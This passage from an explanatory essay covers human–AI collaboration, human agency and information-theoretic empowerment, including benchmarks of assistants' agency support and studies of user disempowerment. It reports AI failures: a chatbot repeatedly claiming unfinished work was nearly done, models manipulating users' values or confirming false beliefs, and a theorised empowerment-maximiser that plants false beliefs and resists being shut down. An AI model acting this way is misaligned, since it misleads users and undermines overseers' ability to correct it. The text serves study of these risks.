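Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for gains that come from the joint process, such as questioning the AI, catching its errors and deciding whose answer to use. Their gains of 16 and 24 points compare people with AI to people alone, so they count as augmentation under the definitions above. But people with either model also did better than the better partner alone, which is synergy in the stricter sense. People also did better with AI on questions that the AI could not solve alone, where copying its answer would not have helped.

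The pair then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it, partly because people often follow wrong AI answers. This fits the idea that conversation helps, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so comparing them can't establish that conversation was the cause.

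The AI may also have been capable of answering some of the questions it "could not solve", since a model that fails on a standard prompt may succeed when a person rewords the question or breaks it into parts. The person would still have contributed something, though a better prompt might achieve the same result without them. People whose messages showed that they were keeping track of what the AI knew did better with it, but no better alone. The researchers judged this from the messages themselves, so it may partly reflect skill at writing prompts. The results show that synergy is possible in conversation, but multiple-choice questions and two old models are a narrow basis for saying how common it is.

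### What happens as AI improves

As AI gets better, the person may become the weaker partner in more tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that on decision tasks with checkable answers where the AI is already stronger, adding a human has repeatedly lowered quality unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. The −0.54 from the 2024 meta-analysis is the main evidence for this, and the gap has probably widened in many tasks since then.

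*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the trend to continue. In its model, the person and the AI draw partly on the same information, but the person treats the AI's advice as independent evidence. Suppose the bakery owner and her agent both look at last summer's sales, and the agent's forecast agrees with her hunch. She takes the forecast as separate confirmation, though it rests mostly on the same sales figures as her hunch.

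If the person and the AI share little information, the AI helps her despite this mistake, until it becomes so accurate that it does better without her. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, a stronger one makes them better, and a very strong one should decide alone. With a high overlap, working together is never best. At every level of overlap, the AI eventually does better alone if it keeps improving and people's use of it does not.

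The conclusion depends on that last condition. A person who combined the two sources perfectly could never do worse with the AI's advice than without it. Training people to recognise shared evidence would therefore delay the point at which AI does better alone.

Developers can also try to make the AI a better collaborator. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on joint tasks that each model could already complete alone. Even the strongest models were far from perfect teammates. They worked with other language models, so it is unclear how well the scores would carry over to work with people. Improving the AI's collaboration also does not by itself give the person more to contribute.

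For tasks with a checkable answer and a clearly stronger AI, the objection seems largely right. If the sales forecast has beaten the owner's guesses for a year, she should probably stop adjusting it by feel. She can still improve it by telling the agent that the road outside will be closed on Saturday, since that adds information without giving her the last word on the number. (Human review of agents' commands is a different case, because it is meant to catch rare and serious harm, which an average accuracy score hardly reflects.)

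### Where there is no right answer

All of these comparisons need a way to score the result. A forecast of Saturday's sales can be scored against the actual sales, but a decision to open a second shop cannot be scored in the same way, because two owners with identical accounts and forecasts could reasonably choose differently.

An investment model in Byun and Wilder helps separate the two parts of such a decision. The decision-maker invests if the probability of success is at least c, the cost of investing relative to the payoff. An AI may well estimate the probability better than the bakery owner can, and someone could check this over many forecasts. The model takes c as given, but for the owner it depends on how much she would mind losing her savings and spending her mornings in a van. If the agent estimates a 70 per cent chance of success and she wants 80 per cent before risking her money,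 she is right to decline, though a researcher who scored decisions by expected profit might count that as an error.

For tasks with a right answer, the averages are evidence about whether adding a person has helped so far, but they are a poor guide to any single case because the results vary so much. In *AutoAnalysis*, about 94 per cent of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between results rather than chance. Someone choosing how to divide up a particular job would learn more from testing the person, the AI and the pair on a few dozen examples than from the averages.

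The averages are much less informative when the person's wishes define success, because researchers score the results against a fixed standard or the opinions of outside judges. A gain on a writing task may mean that the judges preferred the story, even if the writer had wanted a different one. *AutoAnalysis* excludes papers that measured only people's experience of working with the AI. The "AI alone" condition is also hard to define here, because an agent that chose for the owner without knowing what she wanted would be doing a different task. Average synergy, whether positive or negative, is therefore no reason to leave the decision with her or to take it away.

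She can still choose badly by her own standards, for instance by misjudging how tired the driving will make her. An AI might help her foresee this. To find out, researchers would have to ask people a year or two later whether they stood by their choices, and compare their answers with those of similar people who had decided without AI.

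## What it means for a person to keep their agency

Agency is a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting on their own beliefs and values. Suppose the bakery owner opens a second shop and is still glad of it two years later. She may have made the decision herself, or an AI agent may have steered her into a choice that happened to turn out well. The premise that people have a claim to author their own decisions depends on distinguishing these two cases. In discussions of AI, people also use "agency" for four narrower things: control, autonomy, the feeling of agency and getting what one wants.

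### Four notions that come apart

Control means being able to change what happens. Suppose the owner has signed a lease that she can cancel by email until Friday. She doesn't cancel, because the agent keeps telling her that stopping at one shop would be a failure, an idea she rejects whenever she thinks about it calmly. She feels swept along and ends up with a shop she doesn't want. She had control all week, since she could have cancelled at any point, but she had none of the other three.

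Autonomy means acting on values one endorses. Suppose instead that the agent has already signed a lease that nobody can cancel. The owner has thought hard about it and will not risk her house, so she still writes to the landlord and asks to be released. The letter expresses her own values, but she feels helpless as she writes it, and it changes nothing.

The feeling of agency is the sense of being in charge, and a person can have it without affecting the outcome or pursuing what she wants. For example, a planning app might give the owner of a new shop sliders for its size, staffing and opening date. She spends a satisfying evening adjusting them, but she copies the settings of a rival she doesn't admire and plans a shop she never wanted. The app then sends the landlord the same offer it would have sent anyway.

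People can also get what they want without doing anything. While the owner is out of reach on holiday, the agent turns down the lease. She had been hoping for a quiet year, so the result suits her, but she had no part in the decision.

Full agency requires control, autonomy and beliefs accurate enough to act on. Feeling in charge is some evidence of agency, but the feeling can be mistaken, and a result the person wanted may be luck. A company can easily ask users whether they feel capable or count the tasks they finish, but it is much harder to find out whether they acted on values they would stand by.

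### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Two large developers now publish long documents about how their models should treat a person's choices. Anthropic released its current one, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If someone chooses a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should accept that the choice is theirs.

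Askell and Carlsmith also favour "independent thinking over reliance on Claude", but they accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Askell and Carlsmith compare healthy dependence to trusting a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people can reasonably do without checking everything, as long as their trust depends on how reliable the source is. Another reason they favour independent thinking is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

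OpenAI's position has changed more. Its *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and made it a goal to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise it. The version of 29 October 2026, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, includes human agency as one of its five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". The new wording sets a higher standard than the old, because a user can be completely free to customise a tool and still understand less each month.

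The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the OpenAI passage most relevant to the bakery owner. OpenAI warns that a model undermines someone's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can help them consider whether they will regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

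Both companies therefore want the model to speak up and then let the person choose. Anthropic says more about reliance and effects on society, while OpenAI builds its approach on following people's intentions. In March 2026, OpenAI gave human autonomy as a reason for training models to follow a chain of command, a fixed ranking of whose instructions take priority, instead of pursuing the models' own view of what benefits humanity. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as rules for action and Anthropic's constitution as an attempt to form a character, and thinks the October update may have increased that difference.

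Claude has to guess what a person "would endorse on reflection", which is also in some tension with OpenAI's warning to its models not to mistake such a guess for a decision. Anthropic uses the phrase to separate good reliance from bad, not to let Claude override anyone. Still, a system that is confident about what its user would endorse might start acting on its guess.

Both documents describe how the models are meant to behave, not how they do behave. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude may fall short of these ideals. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

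### Testing assistants for agency support

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six behaviours that they think support agency and tested 25 models on 500 simulated user messages per behaviour. GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and rated their quality. The team kept the best 2,000, then picked 500 that were as different from one another as possible.

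OpenAI's o3 graded each reply by starting at ten points and subtracting some for every fault on a list, down to a minimum of zero. In one test, a statistics student wanted to work out why a measure of fit kept falling and asked for guidance without a direct explanation. A reply that suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions kept all ten points. Another reply explained the answer and scored zero, losing seven points for giving the solution away, five for leaving the student nothing to work out, four for asking no guiding questions and two for offering no direction for further learning.

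| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value and a choice that sets it against something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and plans to act on its answer | 39.2% |
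| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being given the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship with the model | 33.0% |

Sturgeon and colleagues call this low-to-moderate support, but they made some of the tests deliberately hard. In early trials, the models consistently left important decisions to the user, so they added arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. The models then typically hesitated but still recommended a course of action. The 39.2 per cent therefore reflects behaviour under pressure and probably understates how often models leave decisions to people in ordinary use.

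Anthropic's models had the highest overall score. They did best at deferring important decisions, with 59.5 per cent against 17.8 per cent for xAI's models, but worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1 per cent against 56.2 per cent for Meta's. The design of the value tests may partly explain the low score. The team gave the simulated users odd values, such as caring about palindromes, to avoid moral controversy. Suppose the bakery owner wants the unit at number 77 because 77 is a palindrome, although number 80 is cheaper. A model that steers her toward the lower rent loses points, even though many people would want an adviser to press the matter a little. The same readiness to push back could help a model when a user tries to hand over a life decision. The xAI models' results are consistent with this explanation, since they did well where supporting agency mostly means following instructions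 and worst on the two behaviours that most require resisting them.

A model scores badly on social boundaries if, for example, it agrees to be the user's boyfriend or financial adviser. The Claude 3.5 models scored between 89 and 94 per cent, but the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12 and 24. Since the older models could keep these boundaries, Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives not to keep building models that do. They accept that some people would think it appropriate for a companion model to agree to such requests. Scores for asking clarifying questions went up instead, so agency support does not simply rise or fall as models become more capable. Twelve of the older models scored under 10 per cent on these questions, while the four newest scored between 62 and 81.

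Sturgeon and colleagues checked the automated grading by having 468 online workers assess 900 of the replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between o3 and the average human score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others. This is reassuring about using o3 in place of a panel of people. The lower figure also means that people disagree a good deal about which replies support agency, and a better grader would not change that.

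Every test consists of one message and one reply, so the benchmark cannot detect an assistant that asks a good question at first but gradually takes over the user's decisions over several months. It can also underrate an assistant that attempts the task instead of asking a question, even though an experienced user may prefer a useful first attempt. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all several generations old by late 2026. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much behaviour can change between versions than of how today's assistants behave.

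### Disempowerment in real conversations

To study real use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. (This is a different idea from the information-theory measure called empowerment.)

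An assistant might assure the bakery owner, with no evidence, that her regulars will follow her across town. It might tell her that growth matters more than her free mornings, when she believes the opposite. Or it might draft a blunt message to her head baker, which she sends unchanged although she would never speak to him that way.

The definition covers autonomy and accurate belief but largely leaves out control. Sharma and colleagues write that even a prisoner can be empowered in their sense, by understanding his situation and acting on his own values within it. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by this definition. Losing a skill matters only when the person needs it to see the situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on that judgement.

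The researchers had only transcripts, which rarely show what someone truly values or does afterwards. They therefore measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these distortions. After a filter removed purely technical conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from none to severe, and the team checked the ratings against human labels. If a user fears a rare disease because of some common symptoms and Claude confirms it without caveats, the potential is severe. If Claude explains that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, there is none. The results count risky conversations and do not show how many people were harmed.

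Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. According to Anthropic, the rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 9.5 per cent, compared with about 1.2 per cent in business and finance. The owner's decision could involve both topics, since a question about a lease can easily become one about her father.

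The team also looked for four amplifying factors, which may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in about 1 in 1,200, and severe dependency in about 1 in 2,500. Severe "authority projection", where a user treats Claude as something like a parent or master, appeared in about 1 in 3,900. The severity of disempowerment potential tended to rise with the severity of each factor.

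Users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average, and this was true of all three kinds. But approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted on distorted value judgements or sent messages that didn't reflect their values. Some wrote that they immediately regretted it, or that "it wasn't me". People who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, perhaps because they still held those beliefs. The users who click these buttons may not be typical, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the findings add to the concern about training models on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, even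 though its developers had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot say why, but more people may have been bringing personal problems to Claude, or the kinds of users who give feedback may have changed.

### What daily users report

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Google-funded study of 51 people who used AI every day. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, which they attributed to using AI over time. The study ran from April to July 2025 in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Most participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices, and 12 gave follow-up interviews.

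People reported feeling better able to finish tasks, think clearly, understand their emotions and deal with other people. Less often, they reported feeling better able to find their way through large institutions. One participant, Koh, had known nothing about support services for his autistic son. After using AI, he said, he could test clinicians' expertise and no longer felt out of control.

These feelings also seemed to make people forgive errors. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot to make an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it anyway. She credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult, and thought it had raised her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80 per cent.

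Many participants also worried. Travis caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Others feared becoming dependent, and few felt better able to influence how AI was changing society. People who were sure of their judgement tended to move on when a chatbot failed, whereas Lila, who doubted hers, spent hours revising emails and then blamed herself for the wasted time.

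Evidence that people feel more capable addresses only part of the worry about disempowerment. The feeling is valuable in itself, and sometimes it comes with results that anyone could check, such as Liam's repaired door. But people can also feel capable while acting on false beliefs, and remain pleased with the conversation. Beacock and colleagues warn that some gains may be illusory, or may come at the expense of what people can do later. Most participants were also using AI every day when the study began, so the sample would have missed anyone who had felt worse off and stopped.

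The two studies are easiest to reconcile if the people with the most to gain also have the most to lose. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential among vulnerable users, and Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable daily lives felt they gained the most. One of these people, Angela, had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She said AI had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A classifier might well have rated some of her conversations as risky, while she might have called the same ones the best advice she ever had. To judge which was right, we would need to know how things turned out and what she thought of them a few years later.

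### When a person asks the system to decide

Sometimes a person gives up a decision on purpose. Suppose the bakery owner, worn out from looking after her father, has read and understood the forecast. She tells the agent that she can't face thinking about the second shop any more, and that she will do whatever it chooses when the lease is due to be signed on Friday. Nobody has deceived her. She can still change her mind before Friday, so she has control, but it is unclear whether she keeps her agency when she hands over the decision.

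Sturgeon and colleagues think an assistant should leave such a decision with the user. They assume that people should not rely on current models for consequential choices in one brief exchange, and they appeal to "sourcehood", or how far a person is the ultimate source of her own actions. If the agent chooses the lease, the owner signs it for reasons that are not her own. The agent may also have to guess how much she minds debt, and it would then be settling a question about her values.

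A person's consent at the time does little to protect their agency. In the risky conversations that Anthropic examined, people asked Claude what they should do and accepted the answer, mostly without being pushed, and some regretted it later. The risk is highest for users such as an exhausted person looking after a sick parent.

On the other hand, choosing whom to trust with a decision is itself a decision, and it is hers to make. People leave choices to surgeons, accountants and spouses, and nobody concludes that they have lost their agency. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself, though their measure counts handing over a moral or value judgement as a sign of risk. If the agent refuses to decide for her, it overrules the one choice she has clearly made, which looks like the paternalism both developers want to avoid. OpenAI describes its new guidance on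 supporting agency as a default, and under the 2025 Spec users could override defaults, so she may be entitled to waive it. Refusing also doesn't guarantee that she will think harder, since she might toss a coin or ask someone who has never seen the accounts.

The case for refusing is stronger when other people have a stake in the choice. If millions of voters asked the same model whom to vote for and did as it suggested, one company's product could swing an election, even if every voter had handed over the choice freely. Claude is meant not to share its opinions on contested political topics by default. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts questions about whom to vote for at about 0.01 per cent of US conversations with Claude. People more often asked where a candidate stood on an issue.

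The owner would bear most of the risk of the second shop, and complying seems better than refusing as long as the agent shows her what its answer depends on. It could say that it would turn the lease down, mainly because she has said she won't borrow against her house, and that its answer would change if she were now willing to. This reply would probably lose points on HumanAgencyBench, but it gives her the relief she asked for, and she can correct it in a few words if the agent has misjudged her. If she only wants a yes or a no, the agent should give her one, because refusing would mean deciding for her that she may not delegate. A ten-year lease is hard to undo, though, so the agent could reasonably offer first to ask the landlord for another week.

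## Empowerment as a mathematical measure of agency

Empowerment measures how open a person's options are. For example, asking the landlord for another week would keep the owner's options open. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, and is defined as the most influence, in bits, that a person's actions could have on what happens later. Developers can calculate it without knowing what the owner wants, which makes it attractive as a goal for training assistants but also leads to most of the objections to it.

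### Counting options in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mutual information is how much, on average, one thing tells you about another. Suppose a friend knows how things turned out with the landlord and tries to work out which email the owner sent. If each email would have led to a different result, the result gives the email away. If every email would have led to the same result, the friend learns nothing and the mutual information is zero. In symbols,

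I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where A is the action, S is the later state, H(S) is the uncertainty about that state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

This number depends on how often she chooses each action. If she always declines, her email and the result share no information, even though she could have written something else. Channel capacity removes that dependence. For a telephone line, it is the highest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out, over all the ways of choosing what to send. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated a person's or robot's actions as the input to such a line and what they later perceive as the output:

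empowerment = max I(A; S), taken over every way p(a) of choosing actions

Suppose the owner can send an email accepting the lease, declining it, asking for a five-year term or asking for another week, and each email reliably leads to a different result. Choosing all four equally often gives the maximum, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent has already signed a lease that nobody can cancel, all four emails lead to the same result, and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that whenever chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states a person can reach and tell apart.

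Empowerment falls quickly when chance affects the outcome. Suppose she can only accept or decline, and the landlord's office misreads one email in ten as its opposite. If she is equally likely to send either, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. Knowing which email she sent still leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Her empowerment is therefore about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the office read every email correctly, and it would be zero if the office misread half of them.

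Empowerment includes only the influence that the owner can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your empowerment. Similarly, an agent that never told the owner how the landlord had replied would lower her empowerment.

The result also depends on how far ahead the measure looks. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) explains that it detects only what someone's actions can reach within a chosen number of steps. Over a week, signing the lease closes off the other three emails. Over three years, a second shop might give the owner more choices than she has now, or the debt might leave her with fewer. Someone has to choose the time span, and that choice could change the advice.

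### Helping without guessing the goal

Klyubin and colleagues looked for something that could guide an animal when it has no specific goal. They pointed out that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Salge and colleagues made the same point with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

Empowerment appeals to designers of assistants because people's goals are hard to infer. Usually the machine tries to work out what the person wants and help with that, an approach that assistance games put into mathematical form. But a machine that acts on a wrong guess can do harm. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, propose increasing the person's influence instead. They compare this to a parent who prepares a child to make important decisions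 without prescribing the outcome.

Empowerment is hard to calculate in complicated settings because it requires a search through every possible way of acting. Myers and colleagues replaced it with effective empowerment, the mutual information between what a person does now and what happens later, summed over time with less weight on the distant future. They calculate it from how the person actually behaves, so an option the person would never take contributes nothing.

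The assistant learns to estimate the person's empowerment by comparing two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's latest action and one that does not. If knowing the action makes the prediction much better, the action must matter. The assistant's reward is the size of that improvement, so it learns to create situations where the person's actions make a difference.

Myers and colleagues tested this in two simple games. In one, a simulated person crosses a grid to reach a goal while the assistant moves blocks. With two blocks, an earlier empowerment method did as well as the new one and learned faster. With five or more, the new method scored much higher, and the earlier one did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The other game was Overcooked, in which two players prepare dishes together. In a cramped kitchen, the new method averaged 91 points, compared with 69 for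 the random assistant and 39 for one that inferred the person's goal. Because the goal-inferring assistant did worse than random, this result is limited evidence against goal inference. No real people took part, and the "human" cook was a program trained to imitate people.

Myers and colleagues proved that high effective empowerment guarantees the person at least a certain average reward, as long as the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that their goals are spread evenly over all of them. The second assumption doesn't hold for the bakery owner, who is far more likely to want a busy shop than an empty one.

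### The Empower algorithm

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long block and then has to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The Empower algorithm trains the assistant to stop before making such an assumption. It uses only finished text and needs no ratings from people.

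1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how likely each token after the cut was, given everything before it. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Multiply these probabilities together one token at a time, and keep the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

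Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.7. The product of the probabilities is 0.95 after one token, 0.855 after two and about 0.77 after three. The fourth token lowers it to about 0.23, which is below the threshold, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

A predictable action carries little information, which limits its empowerment. If the next token is easy to guess, an observer learns almost nothing about where the program is going by seeing the programmer type it. The effective empowerment of writing a token can't exceed the uncertainty about what that token will be. By writing the predictable parts, the assistant brings the programmer sooner to a point where the choice matters.

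But this is only an upper limit, because the name of a variable may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. Small uncertainties also add up. Seven tokens that are each 95 per cent likely have a combined probability just under 0.7, so the assistant would stop after the sixth even if there were nothing to decide.

### Results with programmers

Eighteen people tried Empower in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid with lava. They had 25 minutes without an assistant and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. One was trained with Empower, while the other had no extra training and a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

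| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower therefore made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate. The difference in relevance could be due to chance. People ignored more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. These averages imply that they accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total from Empower, about 17 compared with 21.

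It is hard to tell whether people liked Empower because it stopped at the right places or just because it interrupted them less. Its suggestions were about half as long, and the study did not include an assistant that was equally brief but stopped at arbitrary points. Ellis and colleagues also used a much looser threshold than in their simulations, after people in a pilot tended to prefer it. By their formula, the assistant learned to continue until the product fell to about 0.06, compared with about 0.8 in the simulations. With the looser setting, the assistant in the example above would also have written the fourth token.

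A larger language model simulated a programmer working on 554 competitive programming problems. The abstract reports an average gain of 192 per cent in the success rate over a baseline trained to copy the programmer's next tokens. This is close to the largest gap in the detailed results, where the simulated programmer solved 28.2 per cent of problems with Empower and 9.7 per cent with the baseline. The best alternative, the same assistant model with no extra training, reached 17.0 per cent. With a different assistant model, Empower led the best alternative by just 21.8 per cent to 19.8 per cent.

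Empower still did best in every pairing, which is encouraging for a method that needs no human feedback. But it was compared only with other assistants, so the results don't show how the simulated programmer would have done alone. The solutions used for training were also written by a model. Ellis and colleagues note that everyday code differs a good deal from competition problems and may need a better estimate of what is predictable.

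### When fewer options are better

Salge and colleagues warn that a machine that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that leaves few options, even if someone wants that goal. Myers and colleagues mention a family deciding whether to have a child. Parents have fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. The owner may likewise want the second shop enough to give up the alternatives.

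Long menus are a problem too, because people make mistakes when choosing from them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, observe that a machine maximising empowerment would offer as many options as possible. They propose to measure power by how likely a person would be to reach each of many possible goals if she pursued it. Their preferred measure is the logarithm of the sum of the squares of these probabilities. Suppose a person is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. With two options, she gets what she wants 90 per cent of the time, and her power is about 0.7 bits. Her power peaks at about 1.3 bits with eight options and falls below 0.3 bits with fifty.

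Defenders of empowerment can reply that they preferred more options only "everything else being equal", as Klyubin and colleagues put it. Once the owner says she wants the lease, other things are no longer equal, and the agent should help her get it. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system gives more weight to goals it has learned she is likely to have. That seems sensible, but it brings back some of the guessing that empowerment was meant to avoid.

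### Predictable words with serious consequences

Suppose the agent is drafting the owner's reply to the landlord. Most such letters accept the standard terms, including a personal guarantee, so a language model would assign those words a high probability. An assistant trained with Empower would tend to write them, and the owner could lose her house because of the guarantee.

Part of the trouble is that the probabilities come from a general model and not from her. In the experiments, the model that judged what was predictable did not even have access to the programming problem. Even a perfect model of her would not solve this. If she were certain to refuse the guarantee, her refusal would have no effective empowerment, because the measure depends on how predictable a choice is and not on how much she stands to lose.

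The best reply is that the assistant only makes suggestions. She can read the sentence and delete it, and the programmers in the study were clearly willing to reject suggestions. Ellis and colleagues also say that developers can adapt the estimate of what is predictable to each field. This reply is fairly good for text on a screen but much weaker for agents, and Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that carry out predictable actions automatically. Such an agent would also need a rule for stopping before serious commitments, however predictable they are.

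### Other people's options

An assistant that books every good meeting room for a manager gives the manager more freedom and everyone else less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the way. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

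The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, it disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. Sometimes it stayed on the bystander's goal. Sometimes it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not increase the user's empowerment.

Assistants that inferred the user's goal did this in 49 to 96 per cent of layouts. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, which they did whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. When the empowerment assistant could also freeze the bystander, it had its lowest rate, 27 per cent. The problem is real, but it is no reason to prefer assistants that infer the user's goal.

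Yang and colleagues also tried adding the two people's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham go further and give the most weight to whoever has the least power. At one setting of their formula, no gain for the bakery owner could make up for taking away her head baker's last yes-or-no choice, such as whether to work the four o'clock shift. These formulas make the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to decide how much the baker's freedom should count against the owner's.

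### Influence without understanding

A program that lets a shop owner choose among 1,024 colours for her sign gives her 10 bits of empowerment, while the choice between signing a lease and declining it gives her 1 bit. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove more generally that an assistant that maximises empowerment can choose an interface that gives a person broad influence over things irrelevant to any of their goals, instead of one that would let them reach every goal they might have.

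Empowerment can also stay the same when a person's actions stop producing what she wants. Suppose someone swaps the wires behind two buttons, so that "accept" declines the lease and "decline" accepts it. The result still reveals which button the owner pressed, so she still has 1 bit of empowerment, but if she doesn't know about the swap, she gets the opposite of what she wants every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this kind of rewiring also doesn't change how much an observer could learn about her goal from the outcome.

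Klyubin and colleagues required that people can perceive the results of their actions, and she would find out about the swap soon enough, but by then she might have a ten-year lease. Perceiving a result is also different from knowing in advance what an action will do, or why. Sharma and colleagues include accurate beliefs in their definition of disempowerment, but the bit count doesn't measure whether beliefs are accurate.

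A stronger reply is to measure whether people could reach their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person would reliably reach whichever goal they pursued, their actions must carry a certain amount of information, so their empowerment can't be low. High empowerment, however, guarantees nothing about reaching goals. In simulations with random environments, the two measures were correlated, but the same situation scored highest on both only about half the time.

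Even this doesn't ensure understanding. Heitzig and Potham expect that a machine maximising their measure might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. It would also probably prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. They suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs, in effect accepting that power and understanding need separate measures.

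Empowerment may therefore work better as a warning than as a goal. Before signing a lease, an agent could notice that signing would reduce the owner's empowerment from 2 bits to 0, and check with her first. Once she has decided, it would not try to keep the number high.

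## When the system should stop and let the person decide

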